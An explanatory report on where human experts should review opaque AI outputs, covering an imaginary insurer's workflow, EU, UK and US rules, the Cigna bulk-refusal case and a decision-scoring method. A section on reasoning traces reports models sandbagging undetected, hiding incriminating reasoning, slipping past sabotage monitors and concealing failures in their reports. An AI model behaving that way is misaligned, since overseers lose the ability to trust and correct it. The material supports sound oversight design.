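# Expert review points in AI workflows: using human judgement to govern models that cannot be inspected

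## What expert intervention points are, and why opaque models lead organisations to use them

An expert intervention point is a defined place in a workflow where a named domain expert can change, reject, stop or redirect what an AI system does. The expert is someone qualified in the task itself, such as a radiologist, a claims assessor or a security analyst, rather than someone who builds the model. Organisations set up these points largely because they use opaque models, meaning that neither the users nor the developers can reliably say why the model gave an output or predict what it will do with a new case.

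Take an imaginary insurer that pays a vendor for access to a large language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word) and uses it to draft decisions on household claims. A customer reports a burst pipe. The insurer's software sends the claim form and the policy wording to the model, and back comes a letter that accepts the claim, pays part of it or refuses it. People can step in at all of these places:

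1. A senior assessor writes the instructions that go to the model with every claim, such as which exclusions matter and what evidence a refusal needs.
2. Assessors run the system on old claims whose right answers they know, and can veto the launch.
3. A claims manager lists the kinds of claim the model never receives, suspected arson for instance.
4. The same manager sets the release rule, which settles which drafts go out without review and which go to an expert. Small payouts might go straight out while every refusal goes to an assessor. Sending a case from the AI to a human expert is escalation; research papers often call it deferral.
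5. An assessor reads the escalated draft beside the file and sends it, edits it or rejects it. Editing or rejecting it is an override.
6. A duty manager watches the day's figures and can switch the drafting off if refusals suddenly double.
7. An auditor pulls a monthly sample of the letters that nobody read and decides those claims afresh. The share she judges wrong is an estimate of the release error rate.
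8. A claimant appeals, and an assessor who had no part in the first decision hears the case.
9. A team collects the overrides and the successful appeals and uses them to rewrite the instructions, or to press the vendor for a fix.

Only the fifth of these is what most people picture when they hear that a human checks the AI.

The insurer is invented, but keeping people in charge of decisions is common practice in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, surveyed 196 firms in 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out several steps by themselves. Most of those agents recommend actions, while people make the decisions and carry them out. Only 2% of respondents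 had given agents broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes or start payments, even counting planned deployments. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings rest on only 105 full responses, and they describe the firms that answered rather than the whole sector.

### Where the opacity comes from

The insurer lacks some information about the model because the vendor keeps the training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret, and may update the model without much notice. The insurer can address this through its contract with the vendor. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights, openness about training data and model behaviour, and the handling of model updates among the terms that firms now negotiate. Vendor secrecy also affects high-stakes uses. Third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms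 rate as having high impact, compared with 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported.

A deployer can also lack the technical knowledge to use what the vendor does disclose, such as forty pages of test results that nobody in the claims department can interpret. Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that 46% of firms in the regulators' 2024 survey described their understanding of the AI they used as only partial, while 34% called theirs complete. The firms with partial understanding largely attributed it to third-party models, so in practice secrecy and lack of knowledge are hard to separate. These figures are self-assessments and two years old. Even a firm with good engineers could not fairly claim complete understanding of a language model, though it could of a simple scoring formula.

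Some models are opaque even to the people who made them. A developer can print every weight and follow every multiplication, but cannot reliably turn that arithmetic into a reason, such as "refused because the leak was gradual". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes the procedures by which language models arrive at judgements as only partially understood. In its account, a model computes a probability for every possible next fragment given the text so far, picks one, and repeats, and nothing in that procedure separates a true continuation from a false one. The paper also argues that such models form no beliefs and no picture of the world, which is a contested thesis. The insurer need not settle it, because the same process produces both sound letters and wrong ones, in the same confident prose.

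Contracts and hiring do not help when a model's own developers cannot explain it, and the insurer is still answerable for the letter. *Building AI The Right Way* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) summarises the FCA's October 2026 report on good and bad practice. According to the summary, the FCA accepts that firms may be unable to explain complex AI in technical detail, but holds that they cannot pass responsibility to a vendor or a model. (The next section covers the legal duties.) Intervention points appeal to firms in this position because an expert can at least vouch for the result when nobody can vouch for the process that produced it.

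### How far explanations and reasoning traces help

Developers have tried to make models less opaque by attaching explanations to outputs, for example by highlighting the words in a claim form that most influenced a score. But in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on explanations and on transparency more broadly, and concluded that neither guarantees real understanding or reliable intervention.

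Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reviewer or a second program can read this reasoning trace, which researchers call the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. This helps only to the extent that the trace reflects what produced the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not match what drove their actions, and gave reports that concealed failures.

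OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its trace is less able to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

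However, these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in the company's other evaluations Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also saw no evidence of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. Still, OpenAI itself concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Gizmodo pointed out that several OpenAI researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

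Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The outside safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to humans. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

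Drafting letters about burst pipes is very different from a sabotage test, but an insurer that bases its checks on reading the trace still depends on a property that it does not control and that the vendor has just measured as declining. It is safer to use the trace to find what to check. If the trace mentions clause 14, the assessor opens the policy and reads that clause.

### Four means of control

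The insurer can still act on the model from outside, or have someone else alter it, even if it cannot see inside. Four methods are common, and people often confuse them.

Prompt controls are the written instructions, templates, retrieved documents and rules that steer a model's output without changing its weights. The senior assessor's instruction to "never refuse a claim without quoting the exclusion" is one example. Software that retrieves the customer's policy and gives it to the model is another. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that such retrieval makes answers look more reliable without supplying what makes reliability possible. It does at least help the assessor, because she can check a letter's quotations against the policy.

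Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. The insurer might supply five thousand past claims, each with the letter a good assessor wrote, and the training would shift the model towards producing similar letters.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the weights but starts from ratings. People compare or score the model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. A later section gives the mathematics. Vendors commonly use human feedback before customers see the model, so the letters that reach the assessor already reflect what earlier raters liked.

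Case-by-case review changes one output. The assessor fixes the burst-pipe letter, and the model is exactly as it was.

| Means | What it changes | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt controls | The text and rules around the model | Any deployer, including the customer of a closed model | From the next case, once someone has written and tested the change | Whether the model will follow the instruction on a case unlike the tested ones |
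| Fine-tuning | The weights, through chosen examples | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights; the customer of a closed model only where the vendor offers it | Days to weeks, mostly spent on gathering examples and retesting | What else the training altered |
| RLHF | The weights, through a predictor of human ratings | Mainly developers; few deployers have the raters and engineers, or access to the weights | Weeks to months | Whether the model now does good work or work that raters tend to like |
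| Case-by-case review | A single output | Any deployer with qualified staff | At once for that case, and not at all for the next one | Why the model erred, and what is in the outputs nobody reviewed |

The timings are rough and vary with the project. The most important column for a buyer shows who can use each means. A customer of a closed model often cannot retrain it, which leaves prompt controls, review, and complaints to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which staff rely only on means of this kind and do not change the model. A radiologist corrects the report that an AI tool wrote for one patient. The clinical lead, seeing a pattern, suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.

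The four also interfere with each other. If the vendor fine-tunes the model in March, the assessors' January tests cover a model the insurer no longer uses, even though all the instructions around it are the same.

### Before release, during operation, afterwards

Intervention points also differ in when the person acts. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 research seminar at which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg set out the main possibilities. A person may approve each output before it takes effect, which is the strict sense of "human in the loop". They may instead monitor the system as it runs, with the power to intervene ("human on the loop"), or examine an output afterwards, for instance because someone affected by it objected.

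In the insurer's office, these are the assessor who reviews the draft, the duty manager who can switch the system off, and the auditor or appeal handler. Only approval before release can stop a wrong letter from reaching the customer in every case it covers, but it takes an assessor's time in every case. Monitoring can handle large volumes, but by the time the refusal figures look odd, some wrong refusals have already been sent. Audit comes later still, but it can reveal faults that show up only across many letters. An assessor reading one refusal cannot notice that refusals cluster in a particular postcode. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about fairness between groups, which an overseer has to judge across many decisions over days or weeks.

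Some of the most useful work happens before deployment. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* recounts an example from the FCA's October 2026 report, in which a firm that used AI to refine its replies to complaints first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers. Other firms deployed first and arranged governance later, and when risks emerged, their staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision.

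"Human in the loop" is ambiguous, partly because the phrase has several origins. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents accidents; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and to machine learning, where the person supplies labels and feedback for training. A firm can satisfy the machine-learning meaning without giving anyone the power to stop anything. Sarah Sterz and Markus Langer, in another talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. A box on a process chart does not meet these conditions by itself. An assessor who sees the draft but cannot open the claim file lacks suitable access to the facts. If she can open the file but her manager counts every override against her productivity, her intentions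 may soon stop fitting the role.

### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Her starting point is that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

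Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill decays without use. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator, yet he has to take control when something unusual is wrong and he needs to be more skilled than average. Knowledge also declines without use, because people readily retrieve only what they use often and develop knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

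Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, the operator has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting them.

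The half-hour limit comes from watching for rare signals in real time, which is a different task from assessing a letter, so a claims office should not base its staffing plan on that figure. The argument about skill is more applicable. An insurer whose junior assessors have only ever edited drafts will in ten years have senior assessors who have never decided a claim without one. Mitchell and colleagues think the same irony applies to AI agents, though they call the evidence emerging. Strauch, in a later paper that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, judged the problems she described "still unresolved". Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator, and a claims office could copy these remedies. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest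 investment in training.

### What an expert can judge without seeing inside

Expert review makes sense because people can often judge a piece of work without knowing how it was produced. An insurance assessor doesn't need to understand a model to check its letter against the policy and the claim form, and see that it cites an exclusion for flood damage when the customer reported a burst pipe.

That works only where there is something to check the output against, and where checking takes less work than doing the job again. Suppose every sentence in the letter is accurate, but it leaves out a plumber's report on page 30 of the file. The assessor can catch the omission only by reading the file, which is most of the work the insurer hoped to save. Bainbridge mentions an early experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves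 and had to check the computer as well. The assessor is therefore tempted to read only the letter and judge whether it sounds right. Text from a language model nearly always does, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that people then start to accept plausibility in place of verification.

Other outputs cannot be checked when the model produces them, however much the organisation spends. Mitchell and colleagues note that open-ended work such as long text or code often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Predictions are even harder to check. If the insurer asks the model how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, or how long an injured customer will be off work, the assessor can compare the model's estimate only with her own. If the two disagree, her seniority does not establish which is right. The insurer may find out in a year how long the customer was off work, but it may never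 find out whether a claim it refused without investigating was fraudulent.

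## What laws and professional rules require of human reviewers

Much of the law on AI leaves companies free to decide whether a person checks an output. Where the law requires a reviewer, jurisdictions differ on how much that person must know, see and be able to change. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but they apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The imaginary insurer's letters about burst pipes would probably not count as high-risk.

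### The AI Act's duties on providers and deployers

Article 14 of the Act places the first duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

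- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

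An opaque model can satisfy most of these requirements. An overseer can know that a model often misreads handwritten forms without knowing why. The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a reviewer can be fully aware of the bias and still give in to it. It is also hard to enforce. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective.

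Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

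The second paragraph of Article 26 matters most for anyone setting up review. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that this year's amendments kept the wording. A junior employee who can flag a refusal but needs a manager's permission to change it probably lacks the necessary authority. The Act does not define "support", but it presumably includes enough time to open the file.

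Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Deployers can otherwise organise oversight as they like.

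None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. AI embedded in products that EU safety law covers, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same dates for the oversight article. In *AI's human in the loop means you* (13 November 2026), McClune still gave December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies, and complained that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is. Article 26 describes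 the person's qualities but leaves the choice to the deployer.

### When a human's part is too slight to count

The insurer has duties before 2027, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and does not depend on a high-risk list. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal to pay a claim plausibly has such effects. The article allows exceptions where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

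The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. Having someone click "approve" on everything is therefore not enough. In their view, a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how a regulator is likely to read the article.

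The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

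The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. So even when a person makes the final decision, the scoring can count as an automated decision, depending on how closely that person follows the score.

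The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If the insurer's assessors send out 99% of the model's refusals unchanged, they may be rubber-stamping them, or the model may be good. The insurer would need other evidence, such as records showing that assessors opened the file and sometimes reached a different answer.

In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that cannot explain its model's behaviour may therefore have trouble complying even where Article 22 permits the automated decision.

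Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act permits more such decisions than the EU's GDPR does, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The European Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, so a deployer should check the current wording before relying on it.

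### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

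This test determines which products the FDA regulates as devices, and it does not require clinicians to review anything. Hospitals can still use software that fails the test, but its developer has to meet the FDA's device requirements. An AI tool that reads X-rays fails the first condition, no matter how good its explanations are.

For other software, a doctor can most easily review the basis of a recommendation independently when it follows a simple rule. If a program recommends a blood thinner because a patient scored four points on a published stroke-risk scale, the doctor can add up the points herself. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The developer of a large neural network can describe the training data and report how often the model was right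 in trials, but cannot reliably explain why the model recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

The doctor can check the recommendation against the patient's record and the treatment guidelines, but she is then reviewing the result, not the basis for it. A developer could argue that disclosing the relevant evidence and guidelines supplies the basis. That argument is more convincing when the software retrieves and cites a guideline than when it outputs only a risk score. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, but guidance cannot change the condition Congress wrote into the statute.

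### Cigna's bulk refusals

A qualified reviewer with full authority can still do almost no reviewing. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check claims against a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for refusal and sent it to a company doctor for sign-off.

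Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 121,000 claims. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of people would appeal a refusal of this kind, so appeals would correct few mistakes.

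Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple tool for matching codes that sped up payment for routine procedures, and it denied that the tool was AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. These points have some merit. A fixed list of codes is not opaque in the sense used in this report, and a doctor may not need long to confirm that a test is missing from a list. But a refusal on grounds of medical necessity is a judgement about a patient. The patient may have a good reason for the test that the list does not cover, and someone has to open the file to find it.

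Members of a congressional committee asked Cigna for information in May 2023, and in July patients filed a class action in federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case but let the central claims proceed. He found it plausible that Cigna had broken the terms of its health plans, which left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The ruling means that a doctor's signature was not enough to end the case, though a ruling at that stage does not establish that the allegations are true.

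### California's rules on coverage and dismissal

California has since tightened its own rules on refusals through Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains that a licensed professional must still make an individual determination for each member of a health plan. The Act bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

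Nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the law also appears to cover reviews done after treatment, such as Cigna's. Like other state insurance rules, it generally does not apply to plans that employers fund themselves. The law lets software approve care without a doctor, much as the imaginary insurer's release rule does with small payouts.

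California's newer law on dismissals requires less of the reviewer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision.

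An employer can comply in several ways without much of a check. The statute requires "a human" but does not mention competence or authority. The reviewer may corroborate the output with personnel files or witness interviews, but may also use the same data that produced it. A manager who compares a warehouse worker's low productivity score with the scanner logs behind it will find that they agree, even if the scanner was broken. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

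The rule on proof is tougher. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. An employer that keeps no record of what its reviewer looked at will find this difficult.

California also signed rules for particular professions on the same day. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that Assembly Bill 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes another new law that prohibits lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. The American Bar Association had already advised lawyers in 2024 that how much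 they must verify an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task, and that they remain responsible for the result. These rules place the duty on individual reviewers who could lose their licences, which gives them a strong reason to check the work carefully but also leaves them with most of the risk.

### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks lawmakers rely on the wrong safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and Green argues from experimental evidence, discussed in a later section, that people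 mostly cannot.

If he is right, the mandates could be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency that wants to use an unreliable or controversial algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision, and the public may accept a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Something like this happened in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. Eric Loomis objected that a judge had consulted a risk score whose calculation the vendor kept secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion helped make a secret formula acceptable, although nobody had shown that judges could tell when the score was wrong.

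Green also objects that when an official lets an algorithm's error through, the vendor and the agency can hold the official responsible, even though they chose the tool, set the caseload and decided what the official could see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Green proposes that institutions should instead have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works, before they adopt one. A government agency could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved its justification through a democratic process. Green wrote about governments, and an insurer's software doesn't need democratic approval. The insurer's nearest equivalent would be to mix letters with known errors into the assessors' work before launch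 and count how many they catch.

There are still good reasons to keep the mandates. A reviewer who misses subtle errors may catch obvious ones, and a claimant with unusual circumstances needs someone with the power to depart from the usual answer. If the mandates were repealed, many companies would keep using their flawed tools without a reviewer. The mandates also give courts something to enforce. The plans of the patients who sued Cigna said that a medical director would decide their claims, so the patients could argue that none really had.

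The AI Act also partly addresses the charge that oversight excuses bad tools. It sets separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate system on the promise that someone will catch its mistakes. Article 14 describes human oversight as a protection especially against the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. But even the AI Act does not meet Green's central demand. Even if a deployer appoints a competent, trained and well-supported overseer with full authority, Article 26 does not require the deployer to measure how many errors that person finds.

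## Choosing where in the workflow experts intervene

The law mostly leaves organisations to decide where review happens, and research has not yet settled the question. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of controls on working AI systems. Many of the studies proposed a design or a prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic conditions. An organisation therefore has to choose review points based on its own workflow and then test them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs such testing, partly because a misplaced approval step can weaken the review.

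### What a person can see from each point

The imaginary insurer had nine places where people could step in, from writing the instructions to hearing appeals. The same assessor would catch different errors at each, because she would see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later step. At the insurer, the manager who approves an instruction to refuse gradual leaks never sees the letter that wrongly describes a burst pipe as a gradual leak. Someone who sees every step, though, may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

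Gaube and colleagues sort the points where experts can intervene into three layers. Real-time oversight changes a single output before it does harm, as when the assessor corrects a letter. Systemic oversight changes the model, the task or the way people work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. People in one layer often see a fault that only people in another can fix, so an assessor who keeps correcting the same mistake needs a way to report it to the team that writes the instructions.

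Any overseer needs power and access to the facts. Gaube and colleagues also ask whether the person at each point would notice and understand a warning sign, and whether acting on it would still help. The insurer's duty manager only partly passes this test. She can see that refusals have doubled, but she cannot tell from the totals whether the model is misreading claims or a storm has brought in hundreds that the policy excludes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says more generally that monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. It recommends combining review points according to the stakes, with individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

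IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve only significant steps such as payments, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or let the system run and perhaps audit it afterwards. Organisations also need the option to keep AI out of the decision.

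### Scoring the decisions

The insurer should start by listing decisions, because one letter can contain several. In the burst-pipe letter, the insurer decides whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay. The list should also include steps that only prepare material for someone else, since errors there are easy to miss later. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social survey in which an AI interviewer rephrases questions and chooses follow-ups. A researcher who approves the final results cannot tell from them whether the rephrasing changed what people thought they were being asked. She would need to compare the record of each interview with the approved questions.

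Wu and colleagues propose three criteria for dividing work between people and AI: whether a qualified person can inspect the output and spot a failure, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and what happens if the decision is wrong. The criteria, which came from a workshop of academics, companies and officials, are a sensible start, although nobody has yet shown that workflows designed this way have fewer errors. The insurer also needs to know how many cases there are and how quickly each needs an answer, or it will design reviews that its staff cannot carry out.

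It can score each decision from 1 to 3, where 3 is always the least favourable:

- **Harm:** 1 for an inconvenience or small loss, 2 for a substantial loss, 3 for serious damage to someone's health, home or finances.
- **Reversibility:** 1 if someone will notice the error and can correct it within days, 2 if correction takes weeks, 3 if nobody can undo it or nobody is likely to ask.
- **Volume:** 1 for fewer than 50 cases a week, 2 for up to 500, 3 for more.
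- **Time:** 1 if the decision can wait for days, 2 for hours, 3 for minutes.
- **Detection:** 1 if an expert can see the error on the screen, 2 if she has to open a document linked there, 3 if she could not see it or would have to do the whole job again to find it.

Hospitals already use a similar method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a process can go wrong and scores each one. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital team studied how tissue samples travel from an operating theatre to the pathologist. It scored each failure's severity, frequency and detectability from 1 to 10, with higher detectability scores for failures that staff were less likely to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The radiotherapy team in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* looked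 further into every failure that scored 100 or more, a threshold it chose partly to keep the list manageable.

Multiplication can hide the worst outcomes. A catastrophic failure that is rare and fairly easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 and escape attention, while a minor nuisance scores 3 × 6 × 6 = 108. The insurer would do better to apply rules in order:

1. If detection scores 3 and harm scores 2 or 3, do not use AI for the decision.
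2. Otherwise, if harm scores 3, or harm scores 2 and reversibility scores 3, an expert approves every case.
3. If harm scores 2 and reversibility is lower, an expert reviews selected cases before release.
4. If harm scores 1, release the output and audit a sample later.

Here are the results for seven of the insurer's decisions:

| Decision | Harm | Reversibility | Volume | Time | Detection | Placement |
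|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a claim to the right team | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Later audit |
| Pay a claim under £500 in full | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Later audit |
| Set the amount of a larger payment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Review of selected cases |
| Refuse a claim | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Approval of every case |
| Refuse a hotel room on the night of a flood | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Approval of every case, by an assessor on call |
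| Summarise the file for an assessor who may refuse the claim | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No AI |
| Judge whether a claimant is lying | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No AI |

Refusals score 3 for reversibility because few claimants appeal, even though they can. Cigna expected few appeals against its own bulk refusals. Small payments also score 3, since the insurer would rarely chase a customer for £200, but the loss is small enough to leave to the auditor. Wrongly refusing a hotel room is much worse than wrongly approving one, which only costs the insurer the price of a night's stay. The software can therefore send approvals at once and wake the assessor only for refusals.

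Volume and checking time determine whether the insurer has enough assessors for the review, but they don't change where these rules place it. If the model drafts 300 refusals a week and each takes 20 minutes to check against the file, the insurer needs 100 hours of assessors' time, or about three full-time staff. If it has only one assessor, it can hire more or let the model draft fewer kinds of refusal. One assessor could check all 300 letters at seven minutes each, but would probably stop reading the files.

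The detection score for refusals is the most debatable number in the table. It assumes that an assessor who opens the file will notice when a letter has left something out, such as the plumber's report. If tests show that assessors usually miss such omissions, the score becomes 3 and the model should stop drafting refusals. In the radiotherapy study, two physicists scored each failure separately, then settled their differences in discussion with the team. The insurer could do the same and also record the differences, which the radiotherapy team did not do. If one assessor scores a decision 1 for detection and another scores it 3, that decision should be among the first the insurer tests.

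*RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends human review where the quality of inputs or outputs is harder to judge. This is good advice if software has trouble judging the quality and an expert does not. If the expert can't judge it either, as with the claimant who may be lying, the insurer gets her sign-off but little protection.

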